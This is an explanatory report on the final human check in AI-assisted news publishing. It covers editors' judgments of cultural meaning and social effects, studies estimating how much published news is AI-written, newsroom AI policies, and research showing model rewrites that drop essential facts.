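# The final human edit in AI-assisted news: judging cultural meaning and social effects before publication

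## The final human check and its place in AI-assisted news production

The final check is the last point before publication at which a person can change, hold or reject a news item. Editors made such checks long before computers, but the check has become disputed because news organisations now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to translate, summarise, headline and draft what readers see. AI-assisted publishing means news production in which a model does part of that work. The reviewer may be the reporter, a copy editor or a senior editor, and may have an hour or a few seconds to read the result.

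### One story from reporting to publication

In a hypothetical case, a city council votes to move an annual parade to a different street. Past parades have ended in fights between two religious communities. A reporter at the regional newspaper has the council's documents, a two-hour recording of the meeting and an emailed statement from the parade's organisers.

A reporter can use a model before writing anything, to search documents for earlier votes and transcribe a recording. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares the public policies and guidelines of Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian. It reports that since March 2026 The Guardian has let its journalists use generative AI for a few such tasks, including transcribing audio and analysing parliamentary documents, under human oversight and with a senior editor's explicit permission.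 The editor's permission is also a human check, but it comes before any text exists.

AI-generated text can also enter a news story less obviously, through material such as an email from organisers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on a large set of newspaper articles. The software classed one Calexico Chronicle story as human-written, but the story contained a machine-sounding quotation that a source had probably supplied.

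The next stage is drafting, for which the Plain Dealer in Cleveland uses AI. Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* recounts that an applicant withdrew from a fellowship there after learning that the job involved using an AI writing tool instead of writing. At the BBC, a tool named Style Assist helps rewrite regional stories in the broadcaster's house style. After the draft, newsrooms produce the short texts that many people read instead of the story: the headline, the bullet-point summary, the photo description for screen readers and the phone alert. The BBC also uses AI translation to reach audiences in Poland, Hungary and Romania. Reuters can publish some financial alerts within six to eight seconds.

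People check at several of these points. The reporter compares the transcript with the recording, at least for the quotations she uses, and an editor reads the draft. At the BBC, a journalist must review and approve every AI-assisted story before publication, and Reuters requires its journalists to verify what its AI tools produce. But Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi worked from documents the organisations had published, so these are stated rules, which a busy desk may not always follow. Approving the story also doesn't cover everything produced from it. The parade article may become a headline, an alert and a Polish version within minutes. Each can contain its own errors, and the person who approves the Polish version needs to be able to read Polish.

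Upstream decisions are choices about sources, angle or tool settings that someone makes before a draft exists. They limit what even a careful last reader can correct, and some are nearly invisible by the final check. For example, if the model's search of the council papers missed an objection from residents of the new street, nothing in a smooth draft would show the gap.

### How the text arises, and how people read it

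A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the instruction, any source document and the words so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂), and so on. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of existing writing until it predicts the next token well, then adjust it further towards answers that human raters prefer. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) write in *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on editorial authority in newsrooms that use AI, that these raters often work outside the newsroom concerned, and that their ratings reward plausible language more than a real grasp of the newsroom's values.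 Developers can attach search tools that fetch documents, but the model writes about those documents in the same way, and no step in the basic procedure checks a finished sentence against the facts.

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the source. If the parade article mentions no arrests and the summary gives twelve, the summary contains a hallucination even if police did arrest twelve people. Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 published articles that their detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second, typically an invented quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event. Differences between newspapers may explain some of the gap, since the articles labelled AI-generated came disproportionately from small papers, which tend to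 have fewer editors. The count doesn't show whether the 41 articles went unchecked or whether someone checked them and missed the errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experimenters have measured it in several professions. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that newsrooms may be especially prone to it because people tend to assume computers are neutral, and journalists prize neutrality. A model can also imitate the house style. Clean copy in the right voice has usually meant that an editor has already reviewed it, so experienced readers relax a little, which was sensible when people wrote the copy. Deadlines also increase the risk of automation bias.

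"Human in the loop" means that a person must act on each machine output before it takes effect. Under monitoring, by contrast, the output goes out unless somebody intervenes. The term doesn't specify how much time the person has, what she can see of the source material, or whether she can realistically refuse, so it also covers a reviewer who clicks "approve" on sixty summaries an hour.

### Copy desks and gatekeepers

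The final human check predates language models. On a traditional newspaper, a reporter's story went from the section editor to the copy desk, where copy editors (sub-editors in Britain) corrected it, cut it to length and wrote the headline. Creevy, who was head of editorial at the news-technology firm Kinzen when he wrote about the craft in 2020, describes sub-editors as people who check facts, supply institutional memory and give a publication its voice. He notes that they are also often the first to lose their jobs when newsrooms make cuts. His firm sold a mixture of editors and software, so he had an interest in praising that combination, but one of his examples is useful. When Kinzen introduced automatic topic labels at a local publisher in Belfast, the work turned up sensitive political subjects around a hotly contested date, and these needed careful handling. Even a correct label can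 need review by someone who knows the significance of the date.

Larger organisations also have a standards editor, a senior journalist who rules on taste, fairness, sourcing and corrections across the whole newsroom. The New York Times created such a post in 2003, after its reporter Jayson Blair fabricated and plagiarised stories that passed through its ordinary editing. A standards editor mainly sees the stories that colleagues think to refer, while a copy editor reads most of what a desk publishes.

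Academic study of the last decision goes back to David Manning White's 1950 paper on "the gate keeper", a term he took from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. White asked the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper, whom he called Mr. Gates, to keep every news-agency dispatch he rejected during one week in 1949 and write down why. Mr. Gates used about a tenth of what came in. Many of his reasons were practical, such as lack of space, but others reflected taste or politics, such as that a story was too "Red" or that he didn't care for suicides. White concluded that the selection was highly subjective and based on the editor's own experience, attitudes and expectations. Although the study covered only one editor for one week, the field took its vocabulary from it.

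Later researchers stopped treating gatekeeping as the work of one person. As Sorrentino and colleagues summarise the theory, it now covers five levels: the individual, the routines of the work, the organisation, the institutions around it and the social system. It also covers how journalists order and frame information, as well as whether they let it through. The reviewer of AI output is a rather unusual gatekeeper by these standards. Mr. Gates chose among many dispatches written by other journalists, while the reviewer typically has one draft and, in the review's terms, moves from author to validator. Rejecting or heavily rewriting a machine draft can take more effort than writing the piece from scratch, which pushes her towards light corrections.

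### What the last reader judges

The reviewer of the parade story has four things to judge. The most straightforward is accuracy, such as whether the council voted nine to six and whether the organiser said the words quoted. Law and fairness come next, such as whether a sentence libels a councillor or whether the residents got a chance to reply.

The final check also covers cultural context, the shared knowledge, history and sensitivities that determine what a word, image or tone means to a given audience. In Northern Ireland, a writer who chooses between "Derry" and "Londonderry" can seem to take a side, even though both names are accurate. The parade story will involve similar choices in naming the march, the neighbourhood and the people who live there.

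Last, the editor judges the item's likely societal effects, meaning what it does beyond informing readers, such as causing imitation, stigma, panic or tension between groups. A headline about the new route might bring a crowd to the street if it is sent as an alert on the evening before the parade, but might have no effect a week later.

For the first two judgments, the reviewer can check the text against a recording or a statute, or call a lawyer. To judge cultural meaning, she needs to understand readers who may be quite unlike her, and to judge social effects, she needs to predict them. This report is mainly about these last two judgments. White's finding also applies most strongly to them, because they depend so much on who the reviewer is.

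### How much published news involves AI

No register of AI use in news exists, so researchers estimate that use with detectors, programs that predict from a text's wording whether a machine wrote it. In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared articles from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Russell and colleagues audited American newspapers in the summer of 2025. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) covers Turkish news. The most recent count is in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, for which Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gathered fresh news articles to test whether general-purpose models can recognise AI writing.

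| Study | Material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Over 40,000 opinion and local news articles, 2020–2024 | At least two of three detectors label the article as AI-written | Share of AI-written opinion pieces up about tenfold at local outlets; smallest rise at major outlets |
| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers, June–September 2025 | Pangram 2.0, a commercial detector | 9.1% (5.2% AI-generated, 3.9% mixed) |
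| *From Perceptions To Evidence* | 300 random items per outlet per year, 2023 to January 2026 | A classifier trained to spot rewriting by ChatGPT | About 2.5% |
| Desai and colleagues | 1,000 US news articles and op-eds, 10–11 November 2026 | Pangram 4.1 | 188 labelled AI |

The 9.1% figure is the one to rely on because the sample is large and the error rate is known reasonably well. Two members of the research team work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, so the company's own claim of almost no false alarms isn't enough evidence. But the team also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged only five. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. The project's website, AI News Audit (2025), has since added articles up to June 2026 and re-scored the older ones with a newer version of Pangram.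 The estimate for summer 2025 in its update log is still about 9%.

The other figures need more care. A tenfold rise from a base near zero depends heavily on a few early false positives, and a result of 2.5% is only as reliable as the classifier's error rate allows. The 188 in 1,000 may reflect a doubling in little more than a year, but Desai and colleagues built their set to test detectors, so the figure can't be read as a share of all American news. Much larger estimates cover the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's finding, from a sample of articles and listicles of every kind, that around half of new online articles are mainly AI-generated.

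The share of articles flagged for AI use varied widely in the audit by Russell and colleagues. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 8.0% of English-language articles and 31.0% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. To test whether machine translation explained the language gap, the team translated 300 articles into twelve languages and ran the detector again. Translation usually lowered the AI score, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Rates were lower for war (4.3%), crime (5.2%) and religion (5.3%) than for science and technology (16.1%), but they still matter because a wrong word on those subjects can do harm. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, the rate was 4.6% for opinion pieces and 0.7% for news. Much of the opinion rate came from guest contributors, whose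 flagged articles had involved AI before the newsroom saw them.

These counts miss part of AI-assisted publishing. Detectors can't identify AI transcription or document searches behind a story, and the translation test suggests that they often classify machine translations of human articles as human-written. They also can't show whether anyone read the piece before publication, and readers rarely have another way to find out. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Seven disclosed the use of AI, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on it. The BBC and Reuters have publicly promised that a journalist approves everything, but most papers of the kind where the audit found the most AI text have no such promise on record.

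Opinions differ on the value of the final human check, where one takes place. One view is that a person must make the final decision, because only a person can judge what a text will mean to its readers and be accountable for its effects. Another is that the check is too late and too weak, because the decisions that matter come earlier and a hurried reviewer tends to approve what the machine produced. A third is that newsrooms should reserve human review for risky material and publish routine items without it, so that reviewers have time for the stories that could do harm.

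## The view that a person must decide last

Newsroom leaders mostly want a person to make the final decision on AI-assisted text. The journalist Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. Almost every newsroom she heard from still treated human oversight as the main safeguard for AI-generated content. Editors give several reasons for this. Some show that a person must decide last, but others show only that a person must decide at some stage, which a newsroom could do by giving the model careful instructions before it writes.

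### What editors in southern Africa report

Mandla Radebe and Mbongeni Msimanga, communication scholars at the University of Johannesburg, interviewed senior editors in South Africa and Zimbabwe and summarised the results in South Africa's Sunday Times in 2026. The editors use AI for transcription, summaries, headlines and light editing. In some Zimbabwean newsrooms, AI-generated presenters read the weather. South African papers rarely let a model write a whole article because their editors insist on rigorous checking, which takes time.

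Radebe and Msimanga write that models struggle to interpret satire, local idiom and politically nuanced African contexts. Editors also complained of mispronounced indigenous names and a poor grasp of local nuance. The two scholars blame the training data, which is largely western and contains little text in African languages. If, for example, a columnist praises a minister sarcastically and a model summarises the column as praise, the summary is fluent and each phrase has a match in the original, but it reports the opposite of what the columnist meant. Comparing the two texts word by word would not expose the mistake, but a reader who knows the minister's reputation would see it at once.

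The article doesn't give the number of editors. A chapter from the same university, *Generative AI's Impact on News Production in South African and Zimbabwean Newsrooms*, describes in-depth interviews with senior editors from leading newspapers, who were talking about newsrooms they run. Their answers are good evidence of what editors believe and fear, but not of how often a model misreads an idiom or an editor catches the mistake, since nobody counted either. Practice at the desk may also differ from what the editor describes. *Newswork in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, based on interviews with 30 Zimbabwean journalists, found that they used the tools pragmatically while their organisations remained ambivalent.

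The editors say that journalism must stay under human control, but they also expect AI to put pressure on technical jobs such as sub-editing and layout, and some think owners may use it to justify smaller staffs. That forecast is hard to square with their call for human control, because sub-editors have traditionally made the final check.

### Knowing whom a story touches

Angel Navuri clearly states the best-known argument in *Human judgment in a machine world*, an essay in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen. A machine can summarise information, she writes, but it can't assess "whose voice is missing or whose life may be affected by exposure". Navuri heads advertising, partnerships and events at the paper's publisher, and her essay contains no cases or data, so it is useful as a statement of the view but not as an account of how editors work. The magazine Wired gives a related reason in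 its AI rules, one of 37 sets of guidelines examined in *Guiding the Way* (de-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds, 2024). Wired holds that editorial judgment depends on understanding both the subject and the readership, and that AI can't fully do this.

Suppose that the draft of the parade story quotes a baker who opposes the new route, and names her shop. The quotation is accurate and she agreed to speak. But the reporter, who grew up nearby, knows that it is the only shop on the street whose owner belongs to the other religious community, so the sentence gives an angry crowd an address. The council's papers don't mention this, and neither does the recording. A model could take account of it only if someone had written it down and the software had supplied it. (How much cultural knowledge models have already absorbed in training is a matter for tests, which a later section covers.)

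So somebody with local knowledge has to handle the story at some stage, though not necessarily last. The reporter, for example, could leave the shop out of her draft. The order begins to matter when software works on the text after she has finished. If a tool then writes a photo caption from her original notes, it can put the shop's name back. The argument therefore supports having a person check the story after the last step at which a machine can change the words. If the story comes out in several versions, each version needs its own final check.

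This view also assumes that the last editor has local knowledge, which she may lack. David Caswell, who worked at the BBC during Britain's referendum on EU membership and now advises newsrooms, told the Reuters Institute that the BBC missed the public anger behind the vote because its journalists all lived inside the M25, the motorway around London. An editor at headquarters may be as likely as the model to miss the significance of the parade street. In that case, the reporter's early judgment helps the paper more than the editor's final check.

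### Choosing whether to publish

Editors can't decide whether to run a story on accuracy alone. Navuri's examples of editorial decisions include whether a story may inflame tensions and whether the public interest outweighs the potential harm. She says an algorithm can identify a trend but can't decide whether publishing it serves the public. Editors see this as a choice between different kinds of good. Residents of the new street have a right to know that the parade is coming, but they also have an interest in not finding a crowd outside. There is no agreed way to measure one against the other, so somebody has to choose, and editors think it should be a person who lives in the society affected by the decision.

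There is a good case for making this choice late, because harm depends on circumstances, which can change. A tool may write the alert about the new route at three in the afternoon. If a fight breaks out near the old route at five, the same alert could send people towards it. Approving the alert at three would not have been careless, but only a decision close to publication can take account of the fight.

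The argument that a person must decide last is weaker for news whose effects hardly vary from day to day. When a financial agency sends out an interest-rate decision within seconds, it follows a rule its editors made long before, that such decisions are worth an alert. In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, Agnes Stenbom Swedling, who runs a media foresight lab at the Nordic publisher Schibsted, makes a similar point about company earnings. She imagines one newsroom where AI agents pull company filings, write articles and publish them at once, and journalists are there mainly to take the blame if something goes wrong. In another, the agents write baseline reports and flag unusual patterns, and reporters decide what is significant, interview people and dig further. The second newsroom uses far more human judgment, most of it in the middle of the process. Her essay argues from invented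 cases and tests neither design, but it does show that a newsroom can take human judgment seriously without concentrating it at the end.

The case for having a person decide last is therefore strong for the parade story but weak for the interest rate story, so an editor who wants a person to approve everything needs another reason.

### Having someone to hold to account

Accountability might be a reason for a person to decide last even on routine items, since a newspaper is responsible for those too. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet requires a human to review all published material and places it under the paper's publishing authority. The USA Today Network requires its journalists to take responsibility for errors in any AI-generated content they use. Navuri asks whether the developer, the editor or the organisation is responsible when an algorithm makes a harmful decision, and warns that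 the answer becomes vague without clear human ownership.

Supporters of this view argue that someone must answer for what a newspaper publishes, and that a model can't do so in any useful sense because it has no job, money or reputation to lose. They add that it is fair to blame a person for an item only if she could have stopped it, so a person must have the power to stop each item before publication.

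A person can have that power without reading every item, though. Editors-in-chief have long answered for pages they had not read, because they hired the staff, set the rules and could intervene. The argument therefore shows that a named person needs authority over the whole process, but not that she must approve each text.

The third step can even count against the final check. Stenbom Swedling says that keeping a human in the loop may give only an illusion of accountability and control, and she borrows a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A worker in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure in a system that she didn't control. If the night editor approves a Polish translation and can't read Polish, the paper has a name to put in the correction, but she had no real chance of preventing the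 error. An honest version of the accountability argument has to ask for a reviewer who could have caught the error, and not just for a signature. (What the law requires of publishers is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Keeping faith with readers

Some editors hold this view because they worry about their audience. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, told the Reuters Institute that he fears losing readers if machines tell a paper's stories. Kim Björn Becker, a German journalist who has studied newsroom AI rules, told The Journalist's Resource that many of the organisations writing early policies were worried about losing their credibility or their audience.

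A news organization can create a duty of human review by promising it. The Canadian broadcaster CBC has publicly promised that nothing will go out without direct human involvement and oversight, and that a CBC journalist will have vetted or vouched for all of it. Publishing an unchecked item would therefore break its promise to the audience, even if the item were perfect. Of the editors' arguments, only this one applies in full to harmless copy such as a weather summary.

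But the argument gets its force from how the broadcaster chose to word its promise. Another newsroom could promise that a person will report every story and that software may shorten it, and readers might accept that. Reader surveys, covered later, are better evidence of what readers would accept than editors' guesses.

### How many policies require it

Written policies are a firmer record than interviews because a newsroom has committed itself to them. For *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) contacted 207 media organisations in twelve countries and obtained 52 policies, the latest from July 2023. Two coders read each policy and recorded what it covered.

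| Provision | Policies (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Human supervision in some form | 44 |
| Supervision of AI-generated text or products at any time | 34 |
| Supervision of text or products only sometimes | 5 |
| Supervision of the algorithm, at any time or sometimes | 14 |
| Any mention of algorithmic bias | 19 |
| Any mention of dependence on technology companies | 5 |
| Any mechanism for enforcing the policy | 4 |

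The 44 are 85% of the policies the researchers could get, not of all newsrooms. Of the organisations they contacted, 127 never replied and eleven said they had no policy. Newsrooms elsewhere may be further behind. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a review of 30 research articles published by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), cites a late-2024 survey of 221 journalists in the Global South. About 80% of them said their newsroom had no AI policy, though CNTI expects that figure to have changed since.

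De-Lima-Santos and colleagues describe the irreplaceable role of humans as a recurring theme across all 37 of their documents, but they didn't count how many require supervision. The documents come from 17 countries, and a few are from organizations that aren't newsrooms, such as the software company Adobe and the British regulator Ofcom. Thirty-two are from Europe and North America and none are from Africa or the Middle East, so the sample excludes the countries where Radebe and Msimanga's editors complained of misread idiom.

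The policies are similar, but they aren't independent judgments. Tomás Dodds, a co-author of the 37-document study, says in the Reuters Institute's *AI newsroom guidelines look very similar* that the resemblance made him suspicious. Interviews confirmed his suspicion, he says, by revealing that editors-in-chief or parent companies had written many of the guidelines without consulting journalists. Newsrooms seem to have copied ideas more than wording. When Becker and colleagues compared 52 AI policies by their five-word sequences, the policies were on average less alike than ten ordinary editorial codes. However, 31 of the 52 had been machine-translated, which may have altered the wording.

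### What the policies leave undefined

Policies that require "human supervision" differ in the duties they impose, and such a policy can still let a text go out that nobody has read. Aftonbladet requires a final check in the full sense. The Dutch news agency ANP describes its process as "human-machine-human", with a person at both ends. Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, is also counted as a supporter of human oversight, but it says that a plausibility check of the data replaces the check of each individual item. Its guidelines date from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the approach suits reports that software assembles from a table of results better than it suits free prose.

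CNTI found that few policies turn their principles into concrete steps or set up clear oversight. Some allow "proper" or "appropriate" uses without defining either word. A reviewer at the parade paper could follow such a policy and still not know whether she must compare a summary with the full story, or who decides if she and the reporter disagree about a name. Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, says that in the Latin American newsrooms she knows, formal AI documents rarely become part of daily work. She says journalists there use personal accounts on AI tools without oversight, and the idea of a human in the loop does not work as a practical safeguard.

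The largest gap concerns tools that newsrooms buy from outside, since the policies mainly cover what a tool produces and seldom how to choose one. CNTI gives the example of translation software that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women. A reviewer who sees a doctor called "he" in a single story may have no reason to question it. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that you can tell whether a translation tool is biased toward male pronouns from 10,000 texts, but not from one. Even an attentive person who approves stories one at a time is poorly placed to see that pattern. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, wants people to examine a system's output as a whole as well as checking single items.

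A newsroom could also question the supplier before it buys, but it bargains from a weak position. CNTI describes a 2025 study of the terms of service for 16 AI tools, which found that most let the developer change the terms without notice. So an assurance an editor gets at purchase may not be in the contract a year later.

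## The view that a final check comes too late and is too weak

Horn (2026) writes in *Ein Prinzip, das beruhigt* ("a principle that reassures") that nearly every large media company in Germany requires a human in the loop, but hardly any has written down what that means. He calls the rule a tranquilliser for the industry. Critics like him mostly agree that news needs human judgment, but they doubt that someone who reads a finished draft can supply much of it.

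### Tired reviewers and the cost of checking

Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute, warns in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that automation bias can lead journalists who are worn out or on deadline to approve AI output because it is easier. Simon adds that an explanation from the machine doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Explanations may even make them less careful. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a "moral buffer", a feeling of distance from a text that the reviewer didn't write but believes she has understood and validated. If she reads in a tool's explanation that its choice of sources "ensures balance", she may feel that she has examined the choice when she has only read a justification for it.

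Cifliku and Heuer (2026), in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, a study of local journalism, also mention research suggesting that journalists may be reluctant to reject AI output. Simon's essay is an argument, though, and doesn't measure how often a news desk waves errors through. (A later section covers the experiments, including a Norwegian election study, and the worry that reviewers lose their skills.)

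Simon's other objection is that checking every item undercuts the speed publishers bought AI for. In a survey of 448 newsrooms that the Reuters Institute cites, time saved was the most common measure of AI success, reported by 42%. Suppose a sub-editor needs ten minutes to write a summary and four to check one properly. However fast the model is, she can finish at most two and a half times as many summaries as before unless she checks less. She still saves six minutes on each one, so checking limits the gain without eliminating it. The limit matters more when software makes many versions of a story. Checking a thousand versions at one minute each would take her almost 17 hours.

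The four minutes also depend on who does the checking. Trattner (2026) argues in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that the check takes little effort for whoever did the work. The reporter who sat through the council meeting would notice a wrong vote count at once, while a night editor would have to look it up.

The work often falls on people who have no time for it. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, told the Reuters Institute that middle managers there were "super packed" with daily tasks and the quality of stories, and that she then had to ask them to take care of AI governance as well. Staff at the Indian news site Scroll got tired from checking AI-assisted copy in minute detail, so Scroll now limits how much of it they are expected to review. But because AI governance also includes choosing tools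 and setting rules for them, moving human judgment to an earlier stage would not help Ruoranen's managers unless somebody else did that work.

Simon also doubts the check will do much for readers' trust. In a six-country survey by his institute, only about a third of people thought journalists always or often check what generative AI produces. Even if the check prevents errors, it can't reassure readers who don't know about it or don't believe in it.

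### The line between form and meaning

A publisher could deal with most of these problems by hiring more reviewers. The objection that the check comes too late would apply even if reviewers were rested and had enough time. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this objection. It reports interviews with 16 media professionals, ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia. Some were journalists and others worked in management, production, technology or law.

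The interviewees distinguished form from meaning. They were willing to let a model handle form, which covers language, length, format and tone, as long as the underlying information stayed intact. They wanted journalists to keep control of meaning, which covers factual claims, interpretation and stance. If form could be changed without affecting meaning, newsrooms could have both speed and control. A person would approve the parade story once, and software could then shorten, simplify or translate it as often as needed.

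An interviewee who works in production at a German public broadcaster gave an example of why the distinction fails. Saying that people "opened" their shops again is neutral, but saying that they "could open" them again suggests that something had stopped them, perhaps an attack. Both wordings can be true of the same event, and a tool that rewrites for style might easily swap one for the other. If the parade story said that shopkeepers on the old route "could open" this year, readers might take it to mean that the marchers had kept them shut before, which is an accusation against one community.

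Shortening a report carries a similar risk. A journalist at a Chinese commercial outlet said that cutting a report for social media can remove important context or add the interpretation of whoever shortens it. Human sub-editors also run this risk, but they didn't produce hundreds of versions. A manager at a German broadcaster said that with "a thousand versions or a thousand users" journalists can't read everything.

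Yu and colleagues chose interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional contacts, so the interviews show how some practitioners reason but not how common that reasoning is. The interviewees also had more experience with their own AI tools than with software that rewrites stories for different readers. Much of what they said about such rewriting was prediction, so the team also tested models directly.

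### What the shorter versions left out

The team took 12 published articles from Germany, Australia and China and had four models rewrite each one for five audiences: young people who get their news on social media, radio listeners aged 65 and over, readers with an intermediate command of the language, residents of a small town, and specialists. Each model did every rewrite twice, once with a basic instruction and once with a stricter one to change only the form and keep the facts, attributions, degree of certainty and balance between positions the same. This produced 480 versions.

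Another model rated the omissions in each version and classed none as changing the main idea. Human reviewers agreed with its ratings on all 40 versions they checked.

To look at finer detail, the team used a model to split the articles into 342 pieces of information. A researcher, with a journalist cross-checking, then picked the ones a reader needs to understand each report, such as a central claim, an important number or a qualification. This left 31 essential units, two to four per article. A program estimated whether each version still contained each unit. The retention rate, which is the share of units it found, was about 75% overall.

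| Model | Retention, basic instruction | Retention, instruction to preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The stricter instruction improved results by five to six points on average, but even the best result in the table lost more than one in six essential units.

Versions written for different audiences also left out different information. Yu and colleagues compared pairs of versions using the Jaccard distance, which here is the share of essential units kept in at least one version that were missing from the other. The average was between 0.21 and 0.29, depending on the model. In one German story about turning vacant buildings into affordable housing, DeepSeek's version for readers with intermediate German said that safety requirements would stay in force, but its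 version for young readers left this out. A reviewer who read only the young readers' version would find nothing wrong with it.

These numbers are rough. Each article has so few essential units that losing one can lower its score by a third or even half. The program that scored the versions agreed with human judgment in 91.3% of 103 checks, but only after the team had loosened its threshold using those same checks, so that figure is probably a little high. More importantly, the German and English versions had a target length of 120 to 180 words, which forced the models to drop something. Human sub-editors would have had to cut too, and the team had no versions by them to compare. The 75% therefore doesn't show that models cut worse than people do. The comparison between the two instructions is more reliable because the articles, lengths and scoring were the same for both. It shows that telling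 a model to preserve meaning isn't enough to make it do so.

### Sources that never reach the reviewer

A reviewer can catch a missing safety rule by comparing the short version with the original, but she has no original to check against when the gap arises during research. Yu and colleagues distinguish the sources that exist, those a tool can retrieve, those it presents to the journalist and those the journalist uses. The final reviewer usually sees only the last group.

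Several interviewees had run into such gaps. The Chinese journalist's AI tool couldn't find Arabic material about a foundation in the Middle East. It also couldn't read WeChat Official Accounts, the only place many Chinese companies publish announcements. When she researched a topic she had covered before, it gave her only her own earlier articles. She and her peers mostly saw these gaps as problems of accuracy or craft, and responded by writing a better prompt or doing the research themselves. Few thought the gaps limited whose views got into the news. Their employers may not know about the gaps. One editor at a German public broadcaster, for example, sometimes used her own AI assistant at work because the approved tool didn't do everything she needed.

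To illustrate how sources go missing, the team gave four research tasks to the consumer versions of GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 on 31 October 2026. One task concerned a groundwater permit reported on by the German investigative outlet Correctiv. When asked an open question, GPT-6 and Claude responded that they couldn't find the figures, while Gemini answered that the permit ran until 2040 and allowed 450,000 cubic metres a year. Given a link to the article, all three gave the correct figures, 2042 and 1.3 million. Another task concerned a study of heat waves in northern China, which put excess deaths at 1,036 in its main analysis and 1,308 in a supplementary table. All three systems referred to the study's main findings, but none gave the 1,308 figure without a link, and only GPT-6 gave it with one. The other two tasks involved a Facebook post and a WeChat article. Even with links,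 the systems reported in five of the six answers that they couldn't open the page, and the sixth answer gave an account with no source.

Four hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens. The team also didn't try the same tasks on an ordinary search engine, so the cases are no evidence that chatbots leave out more than Google does. In the permit case, the answers from two of the three systems mentioned the gap, which would have warned the reporter. But the final editor would not have seen that warning, because the draft would not mention the permit. And if the reporter had asked a broader question, such as what people object to about the plant, she might not have known that anything was missing either.

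The residents' objection could drop out of the parade story in this way if they had posted it only on Facebook, and a reporter who started from the tool's summary might never look there. Sorrentino and colleagues cite research in which experts, including journalists, came up with fewer new ideas when they began from a machine's suggestions. But one interviewee pointed out that journalists tend to call the same experts, and that AI can suggest others. The tool may therefore narrow or widen the reporting, and an editor can't tell which from the finished draft.

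### Human judgment before the draft

If the important choices come early, newsrooms need people to make them deliberately. Yu and colleagues want newsrooms to treat recurring prompts, custom assistants and search settings as shared practices that coworkers can review, rather than as private habits. Reviewers would check what information a setup brings up and what it leaves out.

The Danish publisher JP/Politikens started even earlier, before it chose any technology. Its Values Compass came out of a project with university researchers from 2020 to 2024. According to the Reuters Institute's *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech*, the publisher first defines its general purpose, then connects it to reader, journalistic, business and technical values. Reader values include autonomy, and technical values include accuracy. Both the purpose and the values guide how the publisher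 builds a tool.

The compass led to firm rules for the software that recommends articles. The team had built a model to analyse the emotions that articles bring out in readers, but then banned the recommender from using it. The recommender also can't suggest certain types of article, including violent crime, and it has limits on some other topics. People made these judgments about societal effects once, for all readers. Building its own systems also gives the publisher more evidence for such judgments. A member of the project told Copenhagen Business School that the team can test different models and see how each affects the news that readers get.

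But these rules govern which finished stories the software recommends, so they don't stop a drafting tool from writing "could open". *Incorporation of journalistic approaches into algorithm design* (2025) stresses that naming values is only a starting point, and that more depends on how an organisation contests, applies and measures them. Another newsroom probably can't just copy the Danish list. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) relays an argument by Komatsu and colleagues that a newsroom can only settle what "accuracy" or "fairness" means within its own professional setting.

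Sannuta Raghu, who leads AI work at Scroll, has proposed making some of these decisions part of how a newsroom stores its stories. *Introducing the News Atom* describes her design, a metadata blueprint that treats each sentence as a separate unit with 15 labelled fields. The labels record the attribution exactly as the story gave it ("the finance minister said"), the date of the event and any later correction. They also classify the sentence, such as an action, a reaction or an expectation, and separate what a reporter observed from the explanation she added. In the parade story, the baker's prediction of trouble would carry her name and a label marking it as an expectation. A headline tool that used the labels would be less likely to present her fear as a fact.

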